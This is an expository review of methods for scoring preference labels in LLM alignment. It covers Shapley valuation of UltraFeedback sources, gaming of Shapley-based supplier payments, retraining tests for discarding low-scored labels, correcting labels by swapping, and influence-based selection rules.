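In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025, revised 2026), Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues apply Shapley values directly to preference data, valuing whole sources rather than single labels. The data comes from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which GPT-4 scored several answers to each prompt. The team took the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, then divided the pairs into nine sources by where the prompts came from, including ShareGPT conversations, TruthfulQA questions and four parts of the FLAN instruction collection. Because GPT-4 scored every answer, differences in value reflect the prompts and answers, not the care of different labellers.

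Nine sources can form 511 combinations, and the standard method would train a policy on each. Tamine and colleagues train only nine policies, one per source, and use them to reconstruct the other 502. Their method applies to DPO and related algorithms. The experiments mostly use IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with the squared distance from a target gap.

Like DPO's loss, these losses depend only on the difference between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. An answer's log ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy. The difference that minimises each loss is therefore the same whichever policy training starts from.

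Now train on the sources in sequence, with each finished policy as the starting point for the next. Every source adds its own fixed amount to the log ratios, and the order makes no difference. Suppose training on source 1 alone raises the log odds of answer A over answer B by 0.8, and training on source 2 alone lowers them by 0.3. Training on both, in either order, raises them by 0.5. For any set of sources S, the score of a complete answer y is

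log π_0(y) + the sum over the sources i in S of [log π_i(y) − log π_0(y)]

where π_0 is the original policy and π_i the policy trained only on source i. This score equals the answer's log-probability under the combined policy plus a constant that depends on the prompt. It can therefore rank a given list of answers to a prompt, but it offers no practical way to generate new ones.

The argument assumes that each stage of training reaches an exact, finite and unique optimum. Real training stops early, and with DPO the optimum isn't finite if every label on a pair favours the same answer. Uniqueness is an even stronger requirement, since each source would have to determine the ideal gap between any two answers to any prompt. A source of trivia questions has no data on coding prompts, so its effect on coding answers depends on how the network generalises. The argument is therefore a reason to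 try the method, but only experiments can show whether it works.

### Testing the reconstruction

Tamine and colleagues tested the method on four small language models, the smallest with 135 million parameters. They trained each on combinations of three, six and nine sources, in three orders. For 512 held-out pairs, they calculated the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected answer, then averaged how much this gap differed between policies. For comparison, they repeated the same training with three random seeds.

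Changing the order of the sources, or replacing a trained policy with a reconstructed one, changed the gaps by at most twice as much as changing the seed did. Two of the models showed a similar pattern with DPO. This is encouraging, but a Shapley value depends on differences between combinations, and a reconstruction error that consistently favours one source would not average out as random variation does. A more direct test would compare Shapley values from reconstructed policies with those from fully trained ones, which takes only seven training runs for three sources.

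Developers normally pool their data instead of training on one source after another, so the team also compared the two procedures on the smallest model. The differences in the table are average differences in the log-probability gap.

| Number of sources | Sequential versus pooled | Repeats of the same procedure | Ratio | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.3% |
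| 6 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 3.0% |

The two procedures gave similar policies, although the difference grew with the number of sources and could be much larger if the sources overlapped. Suppose two sources contain the same pairs, and 70% of the labels in each favour response A. Pooled DPO training ends with an implied reward gap of 0.85, which correctly predicts a 70% preference for A. Ideal sequential training adds this gap twice, for a total of 1.69 and a predicted preference of 84%. The reconstruction would therefore count a copy of a source as new evidence. The nine UltraFeedback sources probably avoid most of this problem because they contain different prompts.

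### What the nine sources were worth

To value the sources, Tamine and colleagues used the original model to generate 16 short answers to each of 512 prompts. For each combination of sources, they picked the answer to each prompt that had the highest reconstructed score under that combination. They then graded the picks with a reward model and used the average grade as the combination's performance. They did this for all 512 combinations, including the one with no sources, and repeated the calculation with three reward models.

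The three sets of values were broadly similar. Sources with a large positive value under one reward model tended to have a positive value under the others, while several sources, including most of those from FLAN, had values near zero. ShareGPT and UltraChat stood out from the other sources mainly under UltraRM, a reward model from the team that created UltraFeedback. A developer who paid for sources according to these values would pay different amounts for ShareGPT and UltraChat depending on the reward model.

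In this procedure, the original model writes all the answers, so a source gets credit for helping the policy choose among answers it could already write, but not for teaching it to write a new kind of answer. The sources also kept their original sizes, so a high value may just mean that a source is large. Dividing the value by the number of labels gives the source's average value per label, but a source with a good average may still contain many careless labels.

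### What single labels would cost

Calculating exact Shapley values for 15,000 labels would require training on 2^15,000 different sets. Sampling random orders takes far fewer runs, but each order still requires one training run per label. Tian and colleagues sampled 500 orders for their datasets of 200 items, or about 100,000 runs of a very simple classifier. The same number of orders for 15,000 preference labels would take 7.5 million runs of a reward model. At one minute per run, that would take one machine 14 years.

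A common shortcut is to stop adding labels once performance levels off and give the remaining labels in that order no credit. For the language models, Tian and colleagues also replaced retraining with a kernel method, which approximates fine-tuning by matrix calculations on the original model's gradients. Tamine and colleagues mention another approach, which estimates Shapley values from a single training run by adding up each item's contributions during training. As with influence scores, the accuracy of such estimates depends on how closely the approximation follows real training.

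Extending the nine-source method to single labels would take 15,000 training runs, about as many as measuring every leave-one-out effect. The theory would also help little, because a single label contains almost no information about its own quality. Under IPO with β at 0.1, the loss on any one label is lowest when training raises the log odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by exactly 5, whether the rater read both answers carefully or clicked at random. Any difference in value between labels would have to come from how training on each pair changed the model's scores for other answers.

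### Paying suppliers by Shapley value

Shapley values add up to the total gain, so they seem a natural way to share revenue among suppliers. *TripleWin* (2025), a proposal for a market in data and models, uses them to compensate dataset owners. Paying by Shapley value also penalises bad work. In simulations in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), a supplier with noisy labels earned 57% as much as one with clean labels.

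Burnat and Davidson mainly study how suppliers can cheat by splitting their data between accounts. Suppose two suppliers, Ann and Bob, have data that is worth 1 together and nothing separately. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If Ann splits her data between two accounts so that all three accounts are needed, each account gets 1/3 and Ann collects 2/3. Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both pay each reported account its Shapley value and prevent suppliers from gaining by splitting.

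Duplicate data can also lead to the same payments. Suppose Ann and Bob have identical data, which is worth 1 however many copies are used. Each gets 1/2. If Ann submits her copy again under a second name, the three interchangeable accounts get 1/3 each. Ann then collects 2/3, and Bob's pay falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although his data hasn't changed.

The gains were smaller but still large in Burnat and Davidson's simulated market, which had eight suppliers with 60 examples each. Splitting a dataset among three accounts multiplied a supplier's pay by 1.60, and combining splitting with duplication multiplied it by 1.74. Their remedy groups copies and near-copies, values each group as one player, and divides the group's payment among its members. This lowered the multiplier for duplication to 0.96, so duplication was no longer profitable. Suppliers could still gain by dividing different examples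 among several accounts (the multiplier was 1.61), because detecting this requires knowing who owns the accounts.

Data Banzhaf is less vulnerable to splitting. In the first example, Ann's total stays at 1/2 with two accounts and falls to 3/8 with three. But the payments then no longer add up to the value of the data, and scaling them up to match it can restore the incentive to split.

Grouping copies would be risky with preference labels, because raters who independently choose the same answer on the same pair submit identical labels. A developer learns far more about what people prefer from ten such labels than from one label submitted ten times, but software that compares only the content can't distinguish them. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes an asymmetric version of the Shapley value that gives duplicates nothing and protects the original supplier's pay. If independent raters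 chose the same answer, this method would pay only the first.

Buyers can manipulate the payments too. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that someone has to decide how to score a model with almost no training data. They could train it as usual, or treat any set below some cutoff as equivalent to no data. Both choices are reasonable, and neither affects the model that the developer finally uses. But the choice can still change payouts, because a tenth of the Shapley value's weight falls on sets containing less than a tenth of the data. On a dataset of credit records, changing the cutoff within a range of up to a tenth of the records could move the median record's payout by about five times the average payout, and some payouts by up to 15 times that average.

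The choice of performance measure has similar effects. Mean squared error and its square root always rank two models the same way, but they give the data different Shapley values. Diehl and Wilson show that a buyer can search through defensible options like these for the one that most favours a chosen group of suppliers. The search takes little computation beyond that needed for the values. Across their datasets, the choice determined whether 2% to 5% of the items passed a filter that removed the lowest-valued tenth. Data Banzhaf was less sensitive than Shapley values to the treatment of small sets, but about as sensitive to the choice of measure.

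A contract could fix these choices before labelling starts, but some choices would still penalise honest raters. Suppose 70% of the reference labels on one kind of pair favour A, and the buyer pays by reward accuracy. The model's accuracy on these pairs is 70% if it prefers A and 30% if it prefers B. Adding a label for B can therefore never raise accuracy, so a rater who honestly prefers B can't earn anything by saying so. That rater would do better to guess what most people will say, since a label for A can never lower accuracy. If the buyer measured performance by the model's loss instead, some labels for B would earn money, because they keep the model from predicting that everyone prefers A.

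## Whether discarding low-scored labels improves the reward model

Label scores can be used to set payment, but developers more often want to know which labels to discard. To test any score for this purpose, whether it comes from influence functions, Shapley values or rater agreement, they discard the lowest-scored labels, retrain the reward model and check whether it improved. Repeating this with different fractions of the labels discarded gives a rejection curve like the one used in biometrics, except that each point requires training a new reward model.

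### The retraining test

1. Score every training label. If the score needs a reference set, keep that set separate from the test pairs.
2. Sort the labels and discard the lowest-scored fraction, such as 10%.
3. Retrain from the same starting model with the same settings.
4. Measure reward accuracy on test pairs that played no part in scoring, in training or in deciding when to stop training.
5. Repeat for other fractions.

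The main control is to discard the same number of labels at random, which shows what a smaller training set does by itself. A second control discards the highest-scored labels first. If higher scores mark more useful labels, this should harm the reward model more than random discarding does. Each condition also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because two runs on identical labels can differ by more than the gain from filtering.

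The number of training steps can distort the comparison. With 100,000 pairs in batches of 100, one pass through the data takes 1,000 steps. If the developer keeps only 10% of the pairs, one pass takes 100 steps, and the model may do worse because it trained for fewer steps. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by repeating the kept pairs until the set was back to its original size. Each pair in the smallest set then appears ten times, which makes memorisation more likely, but the same is true of the pairs in the random control. They tested eleven fractions, each with its own random control. They trained the model with three seeds on the full dataset, but only once for each of the other points.

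A developer can produce a curve with less compute by keeping the reward model fixed and discarding test pairs instead, but that curve can rise simply because the remaining pairs are easier. Suppose a model ranks 80% of 600 clear pairs correctly and 50% of 400 close ones, for an overall accuracy of 68%. Discarding the close pairs raises its accuracy to 80%, though the model hasn't changed. A developer who filters a dataset before splitting it into training and test pairs will see the same false improvement.

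### How large a gain the test can detect

At 65% accuracy on 1,000 test pairs, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 3 points either way. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 66.5% at the usual 5% significance level, and tests the two models on separate samples. Each sample then needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.665 × 0.335) / 0.015² ≈ 15,700

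or about 16,000 pairs.

Testing both models on the same pairs requires far fewer pairs, because those that both models rank correctly or both rank wrongly don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on 10% of the pairs, the sum of the two variances in the formula falls from 0.45 to about 0.10, and roughly 3,500 pairs are enough. Even then, 1,000 pairs are usually too few, because a 1.5-point gain is a net gain of 15 pairs, which is significant only if the models disagree on fewer than about 60 pairs.

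Adding test pairs doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If accuracy varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a 1.5-point gain takes about seven runs on each training set. Reporting only the best of the discard fractions tested also biases the result upward. With ten fractions and independent noise of one point in each, the best result will look 1.5 points too high on average, even if filtering has no effect.

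Random label errors also have fairly little effect on reward accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in randomly selected pairs from Anthropic-HH. The accuracy of a reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, stayed above 61% with up to 30% of the labels swapped, but the average gap between its rewards for chosen and rejected answers had already halved at 16%. For a larger model, the gap halved at 33%.

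Under the Bradley-Terry model, randomly swapping labels can shrink the reward gap between two responses without changing their ranking. If people prefer A to B by 70 to 30 and 30% of the labels are swapped, A still wins by 58 to 42, but the ideal reward gap drops from 0.85 to 0.32. Removing every random error might therefore hardly change the reward model's accuracy, so a retraining test should report loss on the test pairs as well as accuracy.

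### Pruning with influence scores

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias ran the retraining test on human labels in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*. They used TL;DR, a public dataset from OpenAI in which people chose the better of two summaries. To save compute, they dropped every pair in which both summaries were longer than 24 tokens (word pieces), which left about 8,500 pairs. They also left out the original texts, so the reward model received only the summaries.

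The reward model was a one-billion-parameter Llama with low-rank adapters. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias scored each label by its average influence on 100 reference pairs and discarded the labels that looked most harmful. They then retrained the model from its original starting point and tested it on 1,000 other pairs. Discarding 10% of the labels gave the largest gain in accuracy over the full dataset, 1.5%, but they acknowledge that this gain isn't statistically significant. Discarding 15% gave about the same accuracy as the full dataset.

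Discarding the best labels first had a much larger effect. Removing the best 30% by gradient similarity, the score that leaves out the Hessian, reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the best 30% by influence score reduced it to about 56%. Both scores clearly contain information about the labels, but they may only show which labels follow the main pattern in the data, not how carefully people made them. Suppose 65 of every 100 labels follow a simple pattern, such as favouring the longer summary, and 35 go against it. The 30 most helpful labels would then all follow the pattern, and removing them would leave 35 labels on each side, so the model could only guess.

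At the harmful end, gradient similarity did about as well as random discarding. Influence scores did better at 10%, but that advantage may well be noise. The two scores agreed strongly on the worst labels, and if both methods remove mostly the same labels, the retrained models should perform similarly. The two scores agreed hardly more than chance on the best labels. This pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if, as Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest, the loss curves steeply around harmful labels and is nearly flat around helpful ones, so that the Hessian matters only for the harmful ones.

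### Keeping large reward gaps or small ones

Labels can also be scored with much less compute by taking the reward that an existing model gives the chosen answer and subtracting the reward it gives the rejected one. A large positive gap means the model's rewards strongly support the label, and a negative gap means the rejected answer got the higher reward.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic-HH, each with the data in a different order. They measured the preference strength of each pair as the average gap between the models' scores for the chosen and rejected responses. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs. On held-out pairs, the original labels agreed with GPT-4's choices for 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54% of those near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest.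 Preference strength can therefore be used to find labels that GPT-4 would dispute, but these results don't show that removing them helps.

They also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. The two lowest tenths made the model worse, the next two left it at about 50% accuracy, and the rest improved it. The highest tenth wasn't the best, perhaps because very easy pairs teach the model crude patterns. Training on a tenth alone is a different test from removing it, because labels that do damage by themselves may do little when the other nine-tenths outweigh them.

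In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared filtered sets with random ones of the same size. They kept between 40% and 90% of the pairs, choosing those with the largest absolute reward gaps. Their filter removes close pairs, much as a unanimity filter does, but it needs no extra raters. Reward accuracy on the test pairs was similar for filtered and random sets, but the filtered sets gave higher "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the model assigns to the test labels.

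Calibrated accuracy can rise just because a model becomes more confident. Suppose a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and always gives a gap of 0.85 between the two scores. Its calibrated accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If every gap grows to 3, the rankings stay the same, but calibrated accuracy rises to 68% and the loss worsens from 0.61 to 0.95. Training only on pairs with large gaps would tend to make a model more confident.

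The mathematical argument for the filter is also weak. Lin and colleagues want to reduce the error that comes from having one label per pair instead of many. For a pair on which a share p of people prefer the chosen answer, their error term is

(1 − p)² × gap²

The analysis treats p and the gap as independent, which makes a high and consistent p look best. But it also estimates p as σ(gap). With that substitution, the error is zero for a tied pair, peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and then falls, so the error gives no clear reason to discard ties.

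Lin and colleagues' policies improved even though reward accuracy didn't. With the best filter, GPT-4 preferred the answers of a policy based on Llama-2-7B to the dataset's chosen answers 90% of the time, compared with 80% for both the full data and the best random subset. When they reversed the filter to keep the pairs with the smallest gaps, reward accuracy fell below 50%.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost exactly that reverse filter. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, including negative ones, arguing that these produce the largest gradients. They calculated the gaps with a model already trained with DPO, and trained a different model on the selected pairs. The table gives the resulting accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

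| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

The smallest-gap pairs beat random pairs on all four datasets, though the full dataset was still better on three. These results probably conflict with the earlier ones because a small gap means different things in different datasets. Anthropic-HH has many disputed labels, so a low or negative gap often points to an error. Three of Qi and colleagues' datasets have labels from automated scoring, which may be more consistent, so a low gap there could more often point to a hard pair with a correct label. Neither the gap nor a high loss is enough on its own to distinguish wrong labels from hard pairs.

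### Discarding a little, a lot or nothing

Driss and colleagues compared three gradient-based scores on a larger scale. Their 155,577 training labels came from users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The 6,796 test pairs covered mathematics, science and coding, with labels from qualified raters or answer checks. A half-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the Arena labels had a test loss of about 0.66. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.69, so the model had learned little about the test pairs.

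| Score used for discarding | Test loss with 90% kept | Test loss with 10% kept | Share of the kept 10% that favours the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn (gradient similarity during training) | 0.643 | 1.739 | 80.6% |
| Influence functions | 0.627 | 1.764 | 57.2% |
| TRAK (compressed gradients) | 0.619 | 1.023 | 45.3% |

Discarding the lowest tenth helped with all three scores, but discarding nine-tenths left the models worse than chance. A loss above 1 means a model is often confident and wrong. The kept pairs were also unrepresentative. Labels in the tenth that TracIn selected favoured the shorter answer about twice as often as those in a random tenth, where 39.9% did. A model trained on such pairs could learn that short answers win and then fail badly on test pairs where the longer answer is better, although Driss and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the losses.

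The improvement at 90% doesn't show that the discarded labels were wrong. The reference set covered science and coding, whereas Arena users ask about a much wider range of subjects. An honest, careful label comparing two poems could easily get a low score because it doesn't help with physics questions.

The best method in the comparison weights labels instead of discarding them by rule. Driss and colleagues differentiated through long stretches of training to find how changing each label's weight would affect the reference loss, and adjusted the weights over several training runs. The method lowered the test loss to 0.578 and beat the best discarding method on three other training sets by 0.025 to 0.033. One of those sets included 10,000 labels that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, and the weights on those labels gradually fell.

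Any method of this kind needs a reference set of good labels that could otherwise be used for training. Driss and colleagues tested whether training on those labels would be better. For each budget of science and coding pairs, they either trained on all of them or reserved 250 as a reference set for the weights and trained on the rest. Reserving 250 gave a lower test loss at every budget.

Random selection has been hard to beat when developers choose which pairs to label in the first place. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained policies with DPO on answers the policies had just generated, with other models supplying the labels. They compared random selection with an active method that chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain and then pairs with a large implied reward gap. Active selection didn't consistently improve win rates, and it made each training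 cycle about 20 times slower. It did prevent some failures in the weakest model, Gemma-2B, whose accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection under one judge but didn't fall with active selection. The study tested only one selection strategy, on models of up to seven billion parameters, but it still gives developers a reason not to assume that a plausible score will beat random selection.

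### Correcting labels instead of discarding them

If a label is reliably wrong, swapping the chosen and rejected answers corrects it. In the example with 70 labels for A and 30 for B, discarding a label for B removes a push of 0.70 on the reward gap. Swapping it removes the same push and adds one of 0.30 in the other direction, so swapping does more good than discarding when the label is an error and more harm when it is an honest minority view.

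Whether to discard flagged labels or swap them depends on how many are wrong. Suppose that of 100 flagged labels, 50 are wrong, 35 are right and 15 are on pairs too close to call. Swapping all 100 would correct the 50 wrong labels but make the 35 right ones wrong.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared removing doubtful labels with swapping them. They used five methods to find doubtful labels in four datasets, trained a policy with DPO on each cleaned dataset, and graded its answers with a separate reward model. Removing gave the higher average grade in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The most consistent method removed a label when more than half of six public reward models disagreed with it, and it improved on the uncleaned data every time.

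Some differences are large enough to suggest that these results are noisy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, removing labels that a majority of the six models rejected raised the grade from 6.3 to 8.5. Removing only those that all six rejected, a subset of the same labels, lowered it to 3.3. Label quality probably can't explain both results. The comparison also has no control in which labels were removed at random, and for some methods Yeh and Li tried four removal rates and reported the best.

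In other experiments, swapping labels worked better than leaving them alone. *RLTHF* (2025) swapped every label that a model's reward gap contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in Anthropic-HH and 20% in TL;DR. Policies trained on the swapped labels improved more than policies trained on the originals. The experiment didn't test discarding those labels, so it can't show whether swapping works better than discarding.

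Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that discarding low-scored labels can improve a reward model. Their main reward model, trained on the 26 million pairs that passed their filter, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. Another version, which also used pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped, averaged 88.6. Swapping probably worked because their filter was unusually careful, combining language-model judges with a reward model trained only on labels that people had checked.

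Their tests of the filter's parts support this explanation. In the first round of data collection, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples with human-checked labels raised it by 0.9 more than using the models alone. The tests didn't include a randomly reduced set for comparison, but the filtered sets' smaller size would normally be a disadvantage. The language models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might need less help.

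Developers can also correct a label partially, in proportion to how likely it is to be wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a method that estimates this probability during training. With 20% of labels deliberately swapped, the average estimate was 0.47 for swapped labels and 0.20 for the others. The difference is useful, but the untouched labels are four times as numerous, so they account for about 62% of the total estimated probability of error. Some of the untouched labels may in fact be wrong, since an independent reward model disagreed with 23% of the labels in a clean version of similar data.

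*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is more cautious, leaving every label that matches the model's preference at full weight and adjusting only the rest. With 10% to 30% of labels swapped, the resulting policy beat one trained by ordinary DPO on the clean labels. The paper also proves a limit on correction when each pair has only one label. In a simplified model, no method can reliably recover the swapped labels unless the reward gap is larger than roughly the logarithm of the number of labels. For 100,000 labels, that threshold is about 11.5, a gap at which only one person in 100,000 would honestly disagree. At smaller gaps, a dataset of that size will include some honest disagreements, and with one label per pair there is no way to tell them from swapped labels.

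## Whether a label has a score of its own

The filters described so far attach a number to each label, and a developer might hope to store that number with the dataset and reuse it for the next model. On the third view of quality this is a mistake, because the number belongs to the label only in combination with a model, the rest of the training data and a reference set. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, write the value of a training item as

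φ(z, D, A, V)

where z is the item, D the training data, A the learning algorithm and V the measure of performance, which in their experiments is accuracy on held-out data. A change in D, A or V can change the value of z, although z itself stays the same.

It is hard to dispute that a label's score is defined relative to a model, the other training data and a reference set, since leave-one-out effects, influence scores and Shapley values all need these inputs. This dependence matters in practice only to the extent that the ranking of labels changes when a developer changes one of them.

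A label's score depends on the other training data. If a label is duplicated, for example, the first copy may be worth a lot and the second almost nothing. Routine data preparation can also affect the score. Naggita and LaChance deleted some entries from a complete dataset, handled the gaps in two common ways, and compared the Shapley values of the same data points. The rank correlation was 0.32, which means that a random pair of data points had the same order in both versions about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, one of the two methods deletes every column that has a gap, so the two models also learned from different information.

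### Middling influence trained best

For preference labels, the main evidence for the third view is the study of valuable preference data by Zhang and colleagues. They drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 reference pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, and used DPO to train two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on the training pairs. After each of five passes, they gave every training pair an influence score, using the shortcut that replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. They then split the pairs into thirds by score and continued training a separate copy of the model on each third.

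As expected, the bottom third raised the loss on the test pairs and pushed the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers below zero. With the top third, the test loss fell at first but then, surprisingly, rose, even though the average gap kept growing. Only the middle third lowered the loss steadily. Both models showed this pattern, and it persisted when Zhang and colleagues used overlapping groups of 60% instead of thirds.

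Loss and the average gap can rise together because the loss levels off for large gaps. Suppose two test pairs both start with a gap of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.47. If training moves one gap to 4 and the other to −1, the average gap triples to 1.5 but the average loss rises to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the top third makes the model overfit, producing very large gaps on a few pairs and smaller ones on many others.

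They trace the problem to the reference set, arguing that preferences are subjective, so the reference gradient only roughly follows what people want and extreme scores in either direction are suspect. They add a short derivation in which errors in the reference labels put random noise into every score and weaken the correlation between measured and true influence. That noise would make any ranking less reliable, but it wouldn't make the pairs with middling scores the best ones. With ordinary bell-shaped noise, the pairs with the highest measured scores still have the highest true scores on average. The subjectivity of human raters is also an odd explanation for a result on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels.

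A simpler explanation is that influence scores go out of date. A score describes the effect of a small step from the current parameters, and training on the top third did lower the test loss at first, as the scores predicted. Many steps later, the model was no longer the one the scores were computed for. Similarly, when Heo and colleagues selected instruction-tuning examples by individual influence, they got a redundant set that trained a worse model. If this explanation is right, a label's score can change within a single training run, not only between models. The experiment had no random third for comparison and only 300 test pairs, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

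### A rule that needs no gradients

Zhang and colleagues use the finding to define a rule, truncated influence, that keeps a pair if its score is between a lower and an upper cut-off. Scoring 5,000 pairs for the one-billion-parameter model took about ten hours on one high-end GPU, so they looked for substitute scores that only require running the model forward.

One substitute is the loss difference. Train a copy of the current model further on the reference set, then subtract the pair's loss under the copy from its loss under the current model. The result is positive if learning the reference set also makes the pair's label more probable. For a single small training step of size η,

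loss under current model − loss under copy ≈ η × ∇ℓ · ∇F

where ∇ℓ is the label gradient and ∇F the reference gradient, so the right-hand side is η times the influence score. The copy actually trains for much longer than one step, which makes the equation a rough guide. On the small Qwen model, the correlation between the loss difference and influence was 0.77.

The other substitute is the reward gap that the policy already gives the pair, which requires no reference set. On the small Llama model, the gap's correlation with influence was 0.67 early in training but 0.06 after five passes, probably because a pair the model has learned well has a large gap but almost no gradient, and so almost no influence.

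The final rule keeps the pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures, and takes about five minutes instead of ten hours. Over the first two passes, its overlap with the exact selection (shared pairs divided by the size of the smaller selection) was between 0.70 and 0.78. Much of that overlap would occur by chance because the selections are large. A random 60% of the data contains about 60% of any other selection. Selecting by the reward gap alone still gave an overlap of 0.55 after five passes, when the gap's correlation with influence had almost vanished.

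### What the selected pairs were worth

The main experiments used five models with 0.4 to 8 billion parameters, about 49,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback and another 12,000 as the reference set. The table shows the two largest models' win rates, in percent, on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. Each win rate is against the same model before DPO, with ties counting as half a win.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
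|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| 64% with the largest GPT-4 score differences | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| 64% chosen by an external reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| 64% chosen by the combined rule | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| The 36% that the rule dropped | 61.2 | 58.3 |

Zhang and colleagues report that win rates improved by an average of 13.58% over training on all the data, across all models, benchmarks and two training methods. This is a relative change, not a difference in percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, the win rate across four benchmarks rose from 77.8% to 86.6%, a gain of 8.8 points, or 11.4% as reported. For Qwen3-8B, the paper reports a gain of 15.14%, but its results give 11.2%, or 6.9 points.

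Language models did all the labelling and judging. GPT-4's scores determined the labels. Qwen3-32B compared the answers for the two models in the table, and GLM-4-Plus compared them for the three smaller ones. The experiments show that careful selection from one language model's labels can produce a policy that another language model prefers. Human labels contain more honest disagreement, and the rule might well remove some of it as extreme.

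Training on the dropped pairs gave the worst results, although that set is little more than half the size of the selected set and has no random control of its own. Still, the dropped pairs illustrate how value depends on the other data. Training on them alone raised both models well above 50% on AlpacaEval, so they taught the models something useful, but adding them to the selected pairs lowered Llama's win rate from 87.1% to 78.4%.

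On Qwen3-8B, two earlier methods that also use the trained model's own rewards or answers did about as well as the new rule, averaging 68% across the four benchmarks against 69%. This fits the idea that selection should take the model into account, but it weakens the case for truncated influence specifically.

### How far scores carry over between models

Zhang and colleagues claim that a pair can help one model and harm another. As evidence, they show that the rule selected different pairs for different models, with more overlap within the Pythia family than between families. But two training runs of the same model with different random seeds would also lead to somewhat different selections, and the paper doesn't report how much those selections overlap. A more direct test would be to train Llama on the pairs selected for Qwen, and Qwen on the pairs selected for Llama.

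Much of what makes a pair useful seems to be common to Llama and Qwen. The external reward model selected the same pairs for both, without any information about either. Averaged over AlpacaEval and two other benchmarks, this selection achieved about half of the combined rule's gain on Llama and two-thirds on Qwen. On AlpacaEval, however, selecting pairs by GPT-4's score differences helped Llama but not Qwen.

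Differences in size alone seem to matter even less. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of 40 to 760 million parameters from scratch on each of ten training sets. The sets that gave the largest model a low test loss generally did the same for models trained with 175 times less compute, even on tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. Agreement was weaker for the smallest models on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

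Khaddaj and colleagues also examined scores for individual training items, using image classifiers. They tested how well the scores predicted the largest network's losses after they retrained it on random subsets of the training data. Scores from the largest network had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the actual losses, and scores from networks 1,000 times smaller had a correlation of 0.19. The smaller networks' scores were almost as accurate as the largest network's, but both correlations were low.

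These results don't necessarily conflict with Zhang and colleagues'. Khaddaj and colleagues compared models that shared a design and started from random parameters, while Llama, Qwen and Pythia come from different developers and had already learned different things before DPO began. A preference label's effect depends on what the model still gets wrong, which probably differs more between two developers' models than between two sizes of the same model. A developer could reasonably calculate scores on a small model from the same family as the one it is training, but would need to test scores that someone else calculated for an unrelated model.

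### Changing the reference set

Some methods leave the model out of the formula. *LAVA* (2023) values training data by its statistical distance from the reference set, and *KAIROS* (2025) scores each item by its contribution to the distance between a noisy training distribution and a clean target. These scores are the same for every model, but they still depend on reference data. *Data Distribution Valuation* (2024) notes that such data can be hard to obtain, and constructs its own reference in a market with several vendors. But if the reference comes from the vendors' own data, a vendor earns a high score by resembling the others, whether or not the others are right.

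Min and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the reference set matters for preference labels. In their length experiment, influence scores computed against short chosen answers detected the reversed labels with an AUC of 0.80. When they switched to reference pairs in which the chosen answer was the longer one, keeping the same training labels and reward model, the AUC fell to 0.202. That is almost exactly 1 minus 0.80, so the new reference set had nearly inverted the ranking of labels from most harmful to most helpful.

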